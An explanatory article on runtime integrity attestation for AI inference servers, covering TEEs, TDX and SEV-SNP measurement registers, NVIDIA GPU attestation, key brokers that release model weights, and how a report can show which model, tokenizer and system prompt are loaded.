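# Runtime integrity attestation of AI inference systems and its role in authorizing model deployment

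## What does runtime attestation report, and why would an AI deployment need it?

In runtime integrity attestation, a computer gives signed evidence of the software, configuration and model it is running, and another party checks that evidence before relying on the machine. In AI, it applies mostly to inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. The check may come before someone releases the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model), sends private data, or lets the model serve users. A key inside the hardware signs the evidence, so the machine's operators cannot simply make up a report.

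For example, a hospital might want a language model to summarize patient records. It licenses a 70-billion-parameter model from the company that trained it and rents a server from a cloud operator. The server has eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split across several GPUs. The hospital, the model developer and the cloud operator all depend on this server, and each needs to know something that another could misstate.

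The model's owner needs to know that the weights go only into software it has approved, because a slightly altered loading program could copy them to disk. The hospital needs to know that its records reach the model it licensed and tested, and that the surrounding software does not keep or forward them. The owner could quietly substitute a cheaper model, and the operator could read the server's memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the operator is also at risk, because a tenant's software may be malicious and may attack the machine that hosts it.

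Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and the records on the network, but during inference both sit in memory in readable form because the model multiplies actual inputs by actual weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged them too immature for inference at this scale.

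A customer can't always rely on the operator's reputation, either. In November 2026 Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that some leading GPU rental companies lacked a basic understanding of how to keep tenants apart, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. That is one buyer's impression, but it gives a customer such as a hospital reason to ask for proof.

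### Hashes, signatures and isolated machines

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one of the 70 billion weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. In attestation, a measurement is a component's hash, which the hardware stores in a register that later software cannot erase.

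A hash alone doesn't show where it came from, because anyone could type one. A digital signature, produced with a private key, ties the hash to the key's holder, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In attestation, the private key belongs to the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private key into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine.

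Signed measurements would give little assurance if the operator could alter the program in memory after the machine had measured it. This is why attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that hardware isolates from whoever operates it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties. Isolation is also of little use without attestation, because outsiders could not identify the program being protected.

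A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system and everything on it. The hypervisor, the program a cloud operator uses to run many virtual machines on one computer, can start and stop the confidential virtual machine but in normal operation cannot read its memory. This arrangement can include the hospital's eight GPUs, because NVIDIA offers a mode for its H100 and H200 servers that protects one confidential virtual machine together with eight GPUs and the four switches between them. The attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches.

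According to the survey, TEEs are designed to withstand hostile software, including a hostile hypervisor, but not a person with tools and access to the hardware. Because the hospital rents its server, it has to assess the physical security of the operator's building separately from the attestation reports.

### One report, from the chip to the key

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) names the roles and what passes between them, but does not prescribe a message format.

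| Role | What it does | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine with its GPUs and switches |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result | A checking service run by a chip maker, a cloud company or the model's owner |
| Relying party | Decides what to do on the strength of the result | The owner's key broker; the hospital's own client software |
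| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the processor and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved components should produce | The chip makers for firmware; the builder of the inference software for the rest |

Suppose the server has just started. The processor has measured the virtual machine's initial software, and each GPU and switch has evidence about its own firmware and settings. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device: every part produces evidence, and a lead attester gathers it and passes it on. (Their example is a large network router, but the structure carries over.)

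The encrypted weights are already on the server's disk. The owner's key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, releases it only to a system whose attestation satisfies a policy. The broker sends a nonce, a fresh random value, so that an old report can't be reused. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and adds the public key and the nonce to its evidence, which the hardware signs.

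The verifier first traces the signatures back to endorsements from the chip makers, which shows that genuine hardware rather than a simulator produced the evidence. Then it compares the measurements with the reference values. If both checks succeed, it signs an attestation result with its own key. The broker checks that result against its own policy and, if it passes, encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine then loads the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version of this exchange, the key service checks the evidence itself, so the verifier and relying party are one program, which the RATS architecture allows.

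The hospital has a similar exchange before it sends the first patient record, but its policy may differ from the owner's. The owner wants assurance that the loader cannot leak weights, while the hospital cares more about which model answers and what the software records. The operator can also be a relying party. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the operator's programs use attestation to confirm that the isolated program they launch is valid.

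Reports can take two routes. In the background-check model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employer. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier once and shows it to any relying party that asks. A hospital with hundreds of client computers would probably prefer the passport model, since the verifier would check the evidence once instead of hundreds of times.

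Attestation still requires the hospital to trust someone. NVIDIA makes the GPUs in this server, installs their signing keys and offers the service that checks their reports, so a hospital that uses the service relies on NVIDIA's word instead of the operator's. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation gives the hospital information about the system's trustworthiness, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust it.

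### Signed files, logs and audits

A model's owner can sign the model file so that the hospital can check that it came from the owner and hasn't been altered. But the server could keep the signed file on its disk and use a different one to answer questions. Attestation can rule this out if the measured software checks the model it loads. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attested software image contains the expected model revision and the hashes of its files. A startup program compares the downloaded weights with those hashes before the inference software may load them.

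A log can record each request for months after a system starts, whereas NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. But whoever controls the logging software can change what it records. Attesting that software makes the log more credible, so the two work well together.

An audit can check things that no chip can measure, such as who holds the keys to the server room. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify how far a cloud company restricts its own staff, although a third party did verify this for Amazon's Nitro servers. But an auditor who visits in March cannot establish which program is running in June.

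Attestation also depends on auditing more than its promoters usually acknowledge. A matching hash shows that the server runs a particular program, but the hospital still needs someone to read that program to learn whether it leaks patient records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it, for instance through a build process that gives identical output to anyone who repeats it.

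### From boot chips to GPUs

The technique is much older than its use in AI. Trusted platform modules are small security chips that store measurements of a computer's startup software and sign them on request. By 2007 they were common enough that the US Department of Defense required them in virtually all its new PCs. A module relies on other components to send it the measurements, and it does not hide a running program's memory from an administrator.

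The approach was also controversial. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing", because a machine that can prove its state to outsiders can also be used to enforce their rules against its owner. Critics expected record companies and software vendors to exploit this. They were right about the mechanism, but the hospital wants that property because it runs its work on a server someone else owns.

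Intel's SGX, which reached PC processors in 2015, added isolation by walling off part of an application, called an enclave, from the operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP in 2021 and Intel's TDX in 2023 isolated an entire virtual machine. That suits AI better because a model server includes a lot of software that would be laborious to split into enclaves.

NVIDIA calls the H100 the first confidential computing GPU, and made it available for confidential computing in 2023. RFC 9334, published in January of that year, lists a use case in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only after the customer's device has passed attestation.

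According to NVIDIA, protection has since grown from one GPU to eight, and the Rubin generation extends it to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 reported in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) that on October 21, 2026, NVIDIA added a mode for dedicated servers that lets developers of frontier models manage their own software on other companies' machines.

The best-known AI services have lagged behind the hardware in supporting attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI at inference time, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered attested inference through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented none, though Anthropic had co-written a design. Microsoft had gone further. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its Azure service publishes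 a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

### Authorized by whom, and to do what?

People use "deployment authorization" for three decisions that the hospital should keep separate. The first is a technical gate: the key broker automatically releases or withholds the weight key within moments. The second is an organization's release decision, such as the model's owner clearing a version for medical customers or a hospital committee allowing it to handle patient records. The third is legal permission from a statute, a regulator or a court. Depending on the country and the use, the hospital might need approval of the model as a medical device or a lawful basis for processing the records.

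The RATS architecture deals only with the gate, but it gives a separate role, the relying party owner, to whoever writes the policy that the relying party applies. Human decisions enter through that policy. Someone has to turn "the committee approved version 3" into a list of acceptable measurements and keep that list current. If the committee withdraws its approval and nobody edits the list, the gate will still admit the model. A routine firmware update can also change a measurement, causing the gate to block a model that everyone still wants to run.

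A policy can also be correct but too broad. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. The hospital's licence raises the same problem, because a genuine server running the approved software but rented by somebody else would produce the same software measurements. The owner's policy therefore has to identify the customer or the machine too.

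For all three decisions, attestation is evidence that the model is the approved one, not that it is safe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) defines remote attestation as proof that a program is running as expected and not in a modified form, so what it proves depends on what someone chose to expect. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". If the approved model misreads dosages, the attested server will misread them too, and every signature will still be valid. NVIDIA also acknowledges that attested execution does not prevent software flaws, and says of compliance that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

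The first statement still matters to anyone who cares about the second. Suppose the hospital's doctors spent a month testing the model on old cases and found its error rate acceptable. Their result describes the weights and configuration they tested, and it may not hold for patients if the server is running something else. Without attestation, the hospital has only the owner's and operator's word that the server is running what the doctors tested.

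## How are the processor, the GPU and the software measured?

After the operator switches on the hospital's server, firmware prepares the processor and the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine. Inside it, a second set of firmware starts a boot loader, which starts the Linux kernel, which starts the inference software. Measurement follows the same order. Each component hashes the next one and stores the hash before starting it, so a tampered component has no chance to erase the record of itself.

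The hypervisor belongs to the operator, so on Intel and AMD machines the processor's protected firmware measures the virtual machine while the hypervisor builds it.

### Many components in one register

A processor has only a few measurement registers, and software must not be able to overwrite them. One update rule deals with both problems:

new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Intel's 2025 TDX specification gives the rule for extending a run-time measurement register (RTMR), which starts at zero, as RTMR = SHA384(RTMR ‖ x). Here x is the value being added, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Linux presents these registers as files, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, writing to one extends the old value instead of replacing it.

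In a toy example, one register covers the firmware, the boot loader and the kernel, whose hashes are the two-digit numbers 12, 45 and 30. The hash of a joined pair is the remainder after writing the two numbers side by side and dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 to the firmware's 12 gives 0012, which leaves 12. Joining 12 to the loader's 45 gives 1245, which leaves 81. Joining 81 to the kernel's 30 gives 8130, which leaves 79.

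| What the machine starts | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, loader 45, kernel 30 | 12 | 81 | 79 |
| The same, but with an altered loader, 46 | 12 | 82 | 82 |
| The original three, with the kernel before the loader | 12 | 66 | 49 |

If the reference value is 79, the verifier rejects the other two machines. But an attacker could easily cheat the toy hash by loading the altered loader and then a fake kernel whose hash is 27, because 8227 also leaves a remainder of 79. SHA-384 makes such a value impractical to find.

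The verifier can't tell from the final number which components went into it, so the machine usually also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier uses the log to repeat the calculation from zero and compares the result with the signed register. The log doesn't need its own signature because editing it would change the result.

### From power-on to a signed processor report

On an Intel machine, a program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine. According to an Intel white paper, a loader must check the module's digital signature and record its measurement and version in hardware registers before the module can start any virtual machine.

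As the hypervisor adds memory pages to the new virtual machine, the module hashes each page's address and then its contents, 256 bytes at a time. The module locks this launch measurement, called MRTD, when the build ends. Software inside the virtual machine then extends the four run-time registers with further measurements as it boots.

Cloud providers use the registers differently. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists only the virtual firmware under MRTD. The first three run-time registers cover the firmware's configuration, the boot loader, and the kernel with its command line. The customer defines what the fourth covers. A hospital could therefore match MRTD and the first three run-time registers to their expected values and still know nothing about the inference server, unless the measured software also records or checks it.

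To get a report, the virtual machine calls the module and supplies a value, such as one derived from the key broker's nonce and the temporary public key. The module returns the measurements with an authentication code, made with a key that only the processor can use. Nobody outside that machine can check the code, so a small isolated program called a quoting enclave checks it and signs the contents with a key that Intel's certificates cover. The hospital can verify this signed result, called a quote, from anywhere. If a processor update arrives after the module makes the report but before the enclave checks it, the check may fail, and Intel recommends requesting a new report, several times if necessary.

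AMD's SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine using a separate security processor on the same chip. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk by an AMD engineer (Powell, 2022), gives the rule for updating the launch digest (LD) in slightly simplified form as LD = Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata). The virtual machine's owner can also supply a signed block containing the expected digest. The firmware then refuses to launch the machine if its digest doesn't match, without anyone having to read a report.

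According to Google Cloud, the digest also covers the initial state of each virtual processor, so the same disk image gives different values with 8 and 16 virtual processors. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that the digest doesn't cover the contents of the memory page describing processor features, which the security processor checks against a policy instead.

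SEV-SNP has only this one launch register, so a designer must choose how to measure software that starts later. *C8s* (2026), a design for running applications on clusters of confidential virtual machines, covers the firmware, kernel, ordinary programs and deployed workload with a single digest. The other option is a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the trusted platform modules described earlier. It has more registers, but Google Cloud points out that software rather than hardware attests their values.

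On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the operator's own hypervisor produces the report. A Nitro enclave is an isolated virtual machine split off from a server the customer rents. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists registers for the enclave's image, its kernel and startup files, its applications and the certificate that signed the image. Two more registers hold hashes of the parent server's ID and its access role. The model owner can use these in a policy to distinguish the hospital's server from anyone else's. The customer can calculate the ID's reference value by hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the ID.

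AWS also attests whole servers, through a component called NitroTPM. Its first two registers would normally hold measurements of the earliest startup code, but AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that they always contain constant values so that AWS can update that code safely. Google Cloud similarly leaves the firmware file out of the first register of its virtual TPM. Both choices prevent routine updates from locking customers out. However, a customer who relies on those registers cannot tell when the operator changes the early startup code, although on Google's Intel machines MRTD still covers the virtual firmware.

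### Firmware versions and debug status

A hash match identifies one exact build, but a policy often needs to allow a given release and any newer one. Reports therefore also contain security version numbers, which a manufacturer raises when it fixes a vulnerability. A relying party can set a minimum number and reject a machine whose operator has reverted to flawed firmware.

AMD's system tracks several firmware versions because updates can be provisional. The current version is the one running, the committed version is the oldest one the operator can roll back to, and the reported version is the one shown to the virtual machine. Powell gives the rule as reported ≤ committed ≤ current. An operator may report an older version than it runs to avoid disrupting customers who aren't ready for the new one.

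The security processor derives its signing key from the reported versions and a secret unique to the chip. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists four of these versions: those of the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode (low-level code that controls the main processor). AMD issues the certificate for that key, so a verifier doesn't have to rely only on the version numbers in the report. The virtual machine can instead request a signature made with a key that the operator has loaded from AMD's key service, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

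Debug status matters even more, because Intel's specification lets the hypervisor read and write the private memory of any virtual machine built in debug mode. That setting has its own field in the report and is not part of MRTD, so a policy that compares only software hashes would admit a debug machine with the right hashes, even though the operator could copy patient records from its memory.

AMD's report likewise has a policy field that shows whether the virtual machine allows debugging. AWS instead fills the registers of an enclave started in debug mode with zeros, which cannot match any sensible policy.

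### Files that load after the kernel

Once the kernel is running, it starts many more programs, which the launch measurement may not cover. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures them. Before the kernel loads a program, shared library or kernel module, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends a register with that entry. On Google Cloud, this is register 10 of the virtual TPM. The verifier recalculates the register from the log and then compares each file's hash with its reference value. For the hospital's server, the log might list the Python interpreter, the inference server's libraries and the NVIDIA driver.

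Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, propose using the log to check both that every component in the approved software inventory is present and that nothing outside it has loaded. MITRE, a US research organization, wrote the framework with two companies in the field, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It is a draft for public review and has not been adopted as a standard.

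Much AI inference software uses Python, and Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss scripts loaded dynamically and code generated while a program runs. The log would show the correct hash for the interpreter, whatever code it then ran. They also consider it too slow to hash model files of more than 100 gigabytes at startup, so they check the weights differently. Because IMA is part of the kernel, its log can be trusted only if the kernel's own measurement matches the expected value. IMA also adds no new entry when a program already in memory changes, which is one reason to repeat measurements.

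An administrator can also compromise a system without changing any measured file. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that administrators of Kubernetes, a program many companies use to manage their servers, can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The paper's system adds a kernel module, measured at boot, that hashes the running AI application and signs the result. A separate service then gives the secrets to that application rather than to the whole virtual machine. The system also disables memory dumps, which an administrator could otherwise use to copy the secrets.

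### The GPU's own report

None of these measurements covers the eight GPUs. The processor measures the virtual machine's memory, and a GPU is a separate device with its own firmware and memory. Intel's specification provides no mechanism for trusted devices unless the machine has a newer extension called TDX Connect. Without it, software in the virtual machine has to protect the data it exchanges with a device. An operator could attach a GPU with old firmware, or with its protections switched off, without changing the processor's launch measurement.

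NVIDIA has only partly disclosed how its GPUs measure themselves. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from its closed software and compared what they observed with NVIDIA's patents. Some internal steps are still unclear, such as which of the GPU's small security processors produces the attestation report.

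The GPU starts with a secure boot, which rejects any firmware that lacks a valid signature. Measurement instead records whatever runs. The GPU needs both because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

The fused key mentioned earlier is the GPU's device identity key. During startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with the measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs reports. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and further certificates link that certificate to NVIDIA. Three of the five certificates come from the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

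The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a firmware component or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and the GPU's startup firmware, and the verifier uses those identifiers to download reference integrity manifests, signed files in which NVIDIA lists the acceptable measurements for each release. If every record matches, the software in the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work. The driver version matters partly because NVIDIA usually ships some of the GPU's firmware in the driver package, and the driver sends that firmware to the GPU at startup.

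The verifier must also confirm that the GPU is in confidential computing mode. In this mode the GPU blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues tested part of this isolation by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte space of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. The researchers couldn't tell what most of these were for and called on NVIDIA to explain them.

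### One processor and eight GPUs

A GPU report, in turn, doesn't identify the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) therefore describes verification as a TDX quote together with an NVIDIA GPU report. But two valid reports could come from different servers or different days. For example, an operator might pair a fresh TDX quote with a GPU report saved from a better machine.

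A shared nonce prevents this. Spina and colleagues require that the verifier can calculate the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's random challenge and a hash of the public key for the encrypted connection. The processor's report might contain a hash of those two values joined together, and the GPU's nonce might be a hash of that hash. The verifier calculates both and checks that each report contains the right one. A match shows that the two reports belong to the same exchange, but not that the two chips are in the same machine.

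The processor's and GPU's reports can also be linked indirectly. In Gu and colleagues' account, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine. If the processor's report shows that this program is the approved one, and the program stops if the GPU check fails, the hospital can infer that the GPU passed. Schambach and colleagues instead send both reports to the service that holds the secrets, so it can inspect the GPU's evidence directly.

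The hospital's server has to repeat the GPU check for each of its eight GPUs. Spina and colleagues want a separate report from each GPU, and they want the whole machine to fail if any GPU fails. This makes sense for a model split across all eight, because each GPU works on data from every patient record and, if the 140 gigabytes of weights are split evenly, holds 17.5 gigabytes of them. Seven good GPUs therefore cannot make up for a bad one. The verifier also needs the total number of GPUs, since an operator could otherwise leave out the bad one and present seven passes. Spina and colleagues ask for this total along with the individual results, although their GPU section is guidance and not yet a requirement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that already applies a similar rule. It checks all of a machine's attached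 GPUs and takes the machine offline as soon as any part of the check fails.

Even if all eight GPUs pass, some connections may not be private. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell servers encrypt both. If the hospital is worried about someone tapping the links inside the server, its policy should specify the GPU generation and mode as well as a passing result.

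### Who stands behind the signature

Each of these signatures traces back to an organization, which can differ between two chips in the same server. Spina and colleagues distinguish three types of trust anchor, according to who handles the evidence between the chip and the relying party.

| Trust anchor | Path from the chip to the relying party | Whom the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
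| Type A, silicon-rooted | A certificate chain that ends at the chip maker's public root, with no service in between | The chip maker's keys and certificates |
| Type B, provider-mediated | A path that includes a cloud company's credential or checking service | The chip maker's certificates, and the cloud company as operator of a service |
| Type C, vendor-service-mediated | A certificate chain or signed token issued by a service that the chip maker runs | The chip maker, both as manufacturer and as operator of a service |

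AMD's certificate chain for SEV-SNP is Type A, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service fits Type C. AWS Nitro is harder to classify because AWS provides the isolation, measures the enclave and signs the attestation document. Customers therefore have to trust the company that rents them the server, which the hospital hoped to avoid.

According to the draft, none of the types is better in general. Type A leaves the hospital with fewer parties to trust, but the hospital must check the evidence itself or find someone to do so. An attacker who took over a service that signs verdicts could approve any machine. If the attacker instead took over a server that only distributes NVIDIA's signed manifests, they could withhold manifests or send old ones, but couldn't invent new measurements without the signing key.

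Spina and colleagues suggest that end users, who haven't chosen the cloud company themselves, should normally accept only Type A. But their own example of a confidential AI server combines Type A for the processor with Type C for the GPU, so a user who followed the suggestion strictly would have to reject it. The hospital could check the GPU reports with its own software or make an exception for NVIDIA's service. The draft allows such exceptions and requires the server to disclose the trust anchor type for each piece of evidence.

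## How can a report show which model is loaded?

The processor's and GPUs' reports identify chips, firmware and programs. They usually contain nothing about the 140 gigabytes of weights, because the weights are loaded after the launch measurement ends. The virtual machine starts from a fairly small disk image, then downloads the model or reads it from a disk. Keeping the model separate from the image lets one image run many models, and lets the owner update a model without changing the launch measurement. On the hospital's server, the first report also can't include a hash of the decrypted weights, because the owner's key broker releases the weight key only after it receives that report.

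Small models can be an exception. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service built around a public model with 0.6 billion parameters. The application and the files it needs are in a startup image, which the machine measures as it boots. The same approach would give the hospital's server a startup image of more than 140 gigabytes. The usual alternative is to measure a small program that checks the weights.

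### From a measured loader to the weights

The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the November 2026 paper mentioned earlier, works this way. Its test version runs Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on one H100. The inference software, vLLM, comes in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The processor's report covers the virtual machine's image and a policy that lists the permitted containers. For each container, the policy gives the hash, startup command and attached storage. The container's hash covers everything inside it, including a startup loader and the expected hashes of the model's files.

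At startup, the loader checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against its list of hashes, and another program checks the GPU's report. vLLM loads the model only if both checks succeed. A verifier that recognizes the container's hash therefore knows which model the machine will accept, even if the report contains no hash of the weights.

The tokenizer is on the list because it turns text into tokens, the numbered units that the model reads. As Li and colleagues point out, two tokenizers can turn the same text into different tokens, so the right weights could still receive the wrong input.

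An operator might replace the loader with one that skips the comparison, but this would change the container's hash. Li and colleagues tried a similar attack on real TDX hardware by altering their application without changing its self-reported name. The measurements no longer matched, so neither the model's owner nor the client sent any secrets. Someone still has to read the loader's code to confirm that it stops when a hash is wrong. The accountable-disclosure paper leaves this to users or a third party.

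Even an uncompromised loader can check one file and run another. If it hashes a file and then passes the file's location to the inference software, that software opens the file again, and someone may have replaced it in between. Li and colleagues swapped the weight file during this gap. All 180 outputs changed when the software reopened the file, but none changed when the loader built the model from the bytes it had already checked in memory. Loading from memory took a median of 6.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when reopening the file, a difference within the variation between runs.

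A read-only disk image also prevents the swap. The accountable-disclosure system combines a read-only file system with temporary storage in protected memory. This design is meant to keep private data off the host's disks, but it also stops the operator from replacing the weights if the loader keeps them in that memory.

The measured program can also report the hash of the weights instead of comparing it with a built-in list. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source inference server that hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to its evidence, for example in a run-time register. The verifier can trust the hash because it has already checked the server's code. One image can then run any model, and each relying party decides which values of a field such as `model_hash` to accept. The built-in list suits the owner's key broker better because, before releasing the key, the broker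 can check which weights the machine will accept.

### Two minutes of hashing

Spina and colleagues want to avoid the startup delay that hashing causes. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes 2 minutes 20 seconds.

Measurements in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the 140-second estimate is about right. On a machine with TDX and an H100, the paper's software took 10.13 seconds in one test and 27.17 in another to hash inputs and outputs that consisted mostly of a 15-gigabyte model. At those rates, 140 gigabytes would take between 1.6 and 4.2 minutes. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for a month, but it might for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises. Large models usually come as many separate files, so eight processor cores could hash eight files at once and cut the 140 seconds to 17.5,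 if the disk can supply eight gigabytes per second.

Hashing the model again for every question is hard to justify because it takes so long. When Chantasantitam and colleagues attested a single answer, hashing took 27.17 of the 43.31 seconds. In a session of 50 questions, it took 28.25 of 256.19 seconds. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model once at startup and uses that hash in every later attestation.

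A single hash at startup isn't enough if the software leaves the weights on an untrusted disk and reads pieces as it needs them. For training data stored this way, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each piece, as the program reads it, together with its position, then multiply the results in a large finite field. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the program reads the pieces, but it changes if someone alters or moves one. They suggest using the same method for weights that don't fit in memory.

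### Signed manifests and authenticated decryption

A built-in list ties the image to one version of the model, so every update needs a new image and new reference values. The model's publisher can avoid this by listing the files' hashes in a signed manifest, so that the measured image needs only the publisher's public key. Spina and colleagues recommend a signed manifest for the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and suggest Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing project that takes the same approach.

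Signing saves no time, because the loader still has to hash all 140 gigabytes and compare the result with the manifest. As with GPU firmware, old versions also pass the signature check, including one that the publisher withdrew for misreading dosages. If the hospital wants to allow only version 3, the evidence must also include the hash of that version's manifest.

Spina and colleagues prefer authenticated decryption for the weights themselves. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, calculated from the data with the secret key. The machine recalculates the tag as it decrypts the file and rejects the file if anyone without the key has changed it. The hospital's server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time. According to the draft, this provides "equivalent integrity assurance" to hashing.

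| Method | What the loader needs | Who could supply different weights and still pass | Added time for 140 GB at 1 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in the measured image | A list of file hashes | Nobody, unless they also change the image's measurement | 140 seconds |
| Signed manifest | The publisher's public key | Anyone with the signing key, or with an older signed version | 140 seconds |
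| Authenticated decryption | The decryption key | Anyone with that key, or with an older file encrypted under it | Little beyond the decryption itself |

Suppose the hospital's doctors test version 3, and the owner later encrypts version 4 with the same key. The server decrypts version 4, the tag is correct, and the launch measurement hasn't changed, so the hospital has no sign that the model is different. Authenticated decryption is as good as a hash against the operator, because the operator doesn't have the key. But it doesn't protect the hospital from substitution by the owner, which the hospital also wanted attestation to rule out, because the owner can encrypt any model with that key.

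*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, has the same gap. It protects models on a Huawei AI chip with a key that the model's provider shares with the chip. The customer receives an authentication code for the programs that carry out the model's operations, such as matrix multiplication, but not for the weights. The customer therefore can't tell which weights were loaded, although the chip can confirm that they came from the provider.

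Spina and colleagues partly address this by adding that the server should record the resulting digest as evidence. The tag can't serve as that digest because with AES-GCM, which both Dhar's and Li's teams use, anyone with the key can construct a second file with the same tag. A hash of the encrypted file would work only until the owner encrypted the same weights again, which would produce a different file. The hospital needs an ordinary hash of the decrypted weights, which adds back most of the 140 seconds unless the server hashes each piece while decrypting the next.

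Li and colleagues include a hash of the decrypted data in their encrypted package, but a key holder who changed the weights could put in a new hash to match. Their service therefore also checks the decrypted data against an identity approved beforehand. If the hospital has agreed to that identity and the measured software contains it, the owner can't substitute another version without changing the report.

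### What the weight hash leaves out

The simplest detail a report can omit is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits instead of 16, the hospital's model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35. If the owner ships the smaller file, its hash will differ from the original's. But if the inference software quantizes the weights as it loads them, the hash of the original file is still correct, even though the GPUs are multiplying by different numbers.

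Quantization can change a model's answers. Li and colleagues ran one model on a GPU with 16-bit weights and on a processor with four-bit weights. The two produced the same text for 310 of 400 inputs. Accuracy was 62% on the GPU and 60% on the processor, but the model answered 26 inputs correctly only on the GPU and 18 only on the processor. Differences in hardware and software may also have contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

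Chantasantitam and colleagues handle this by attesting the quantization step, with evidence that includes hashes of the original model, the quantized model and the settings that produced it. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate paper, also quantizes the model inside a protected environment, so that an audit of the quantized model can count as evidence about the original.

System prompts and filters can also change what the hospital sees. A system prompt is a hidden instruction before the user's text. An added line such as "keep summaries under 50 words" could make a patient summary omit an allergy. Spina and colleagues want the server to measure the files containing system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when it loads them. They advise developers to keep these rules in separate files so that each has its own hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes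 the system prompt in the attestation for each answer.

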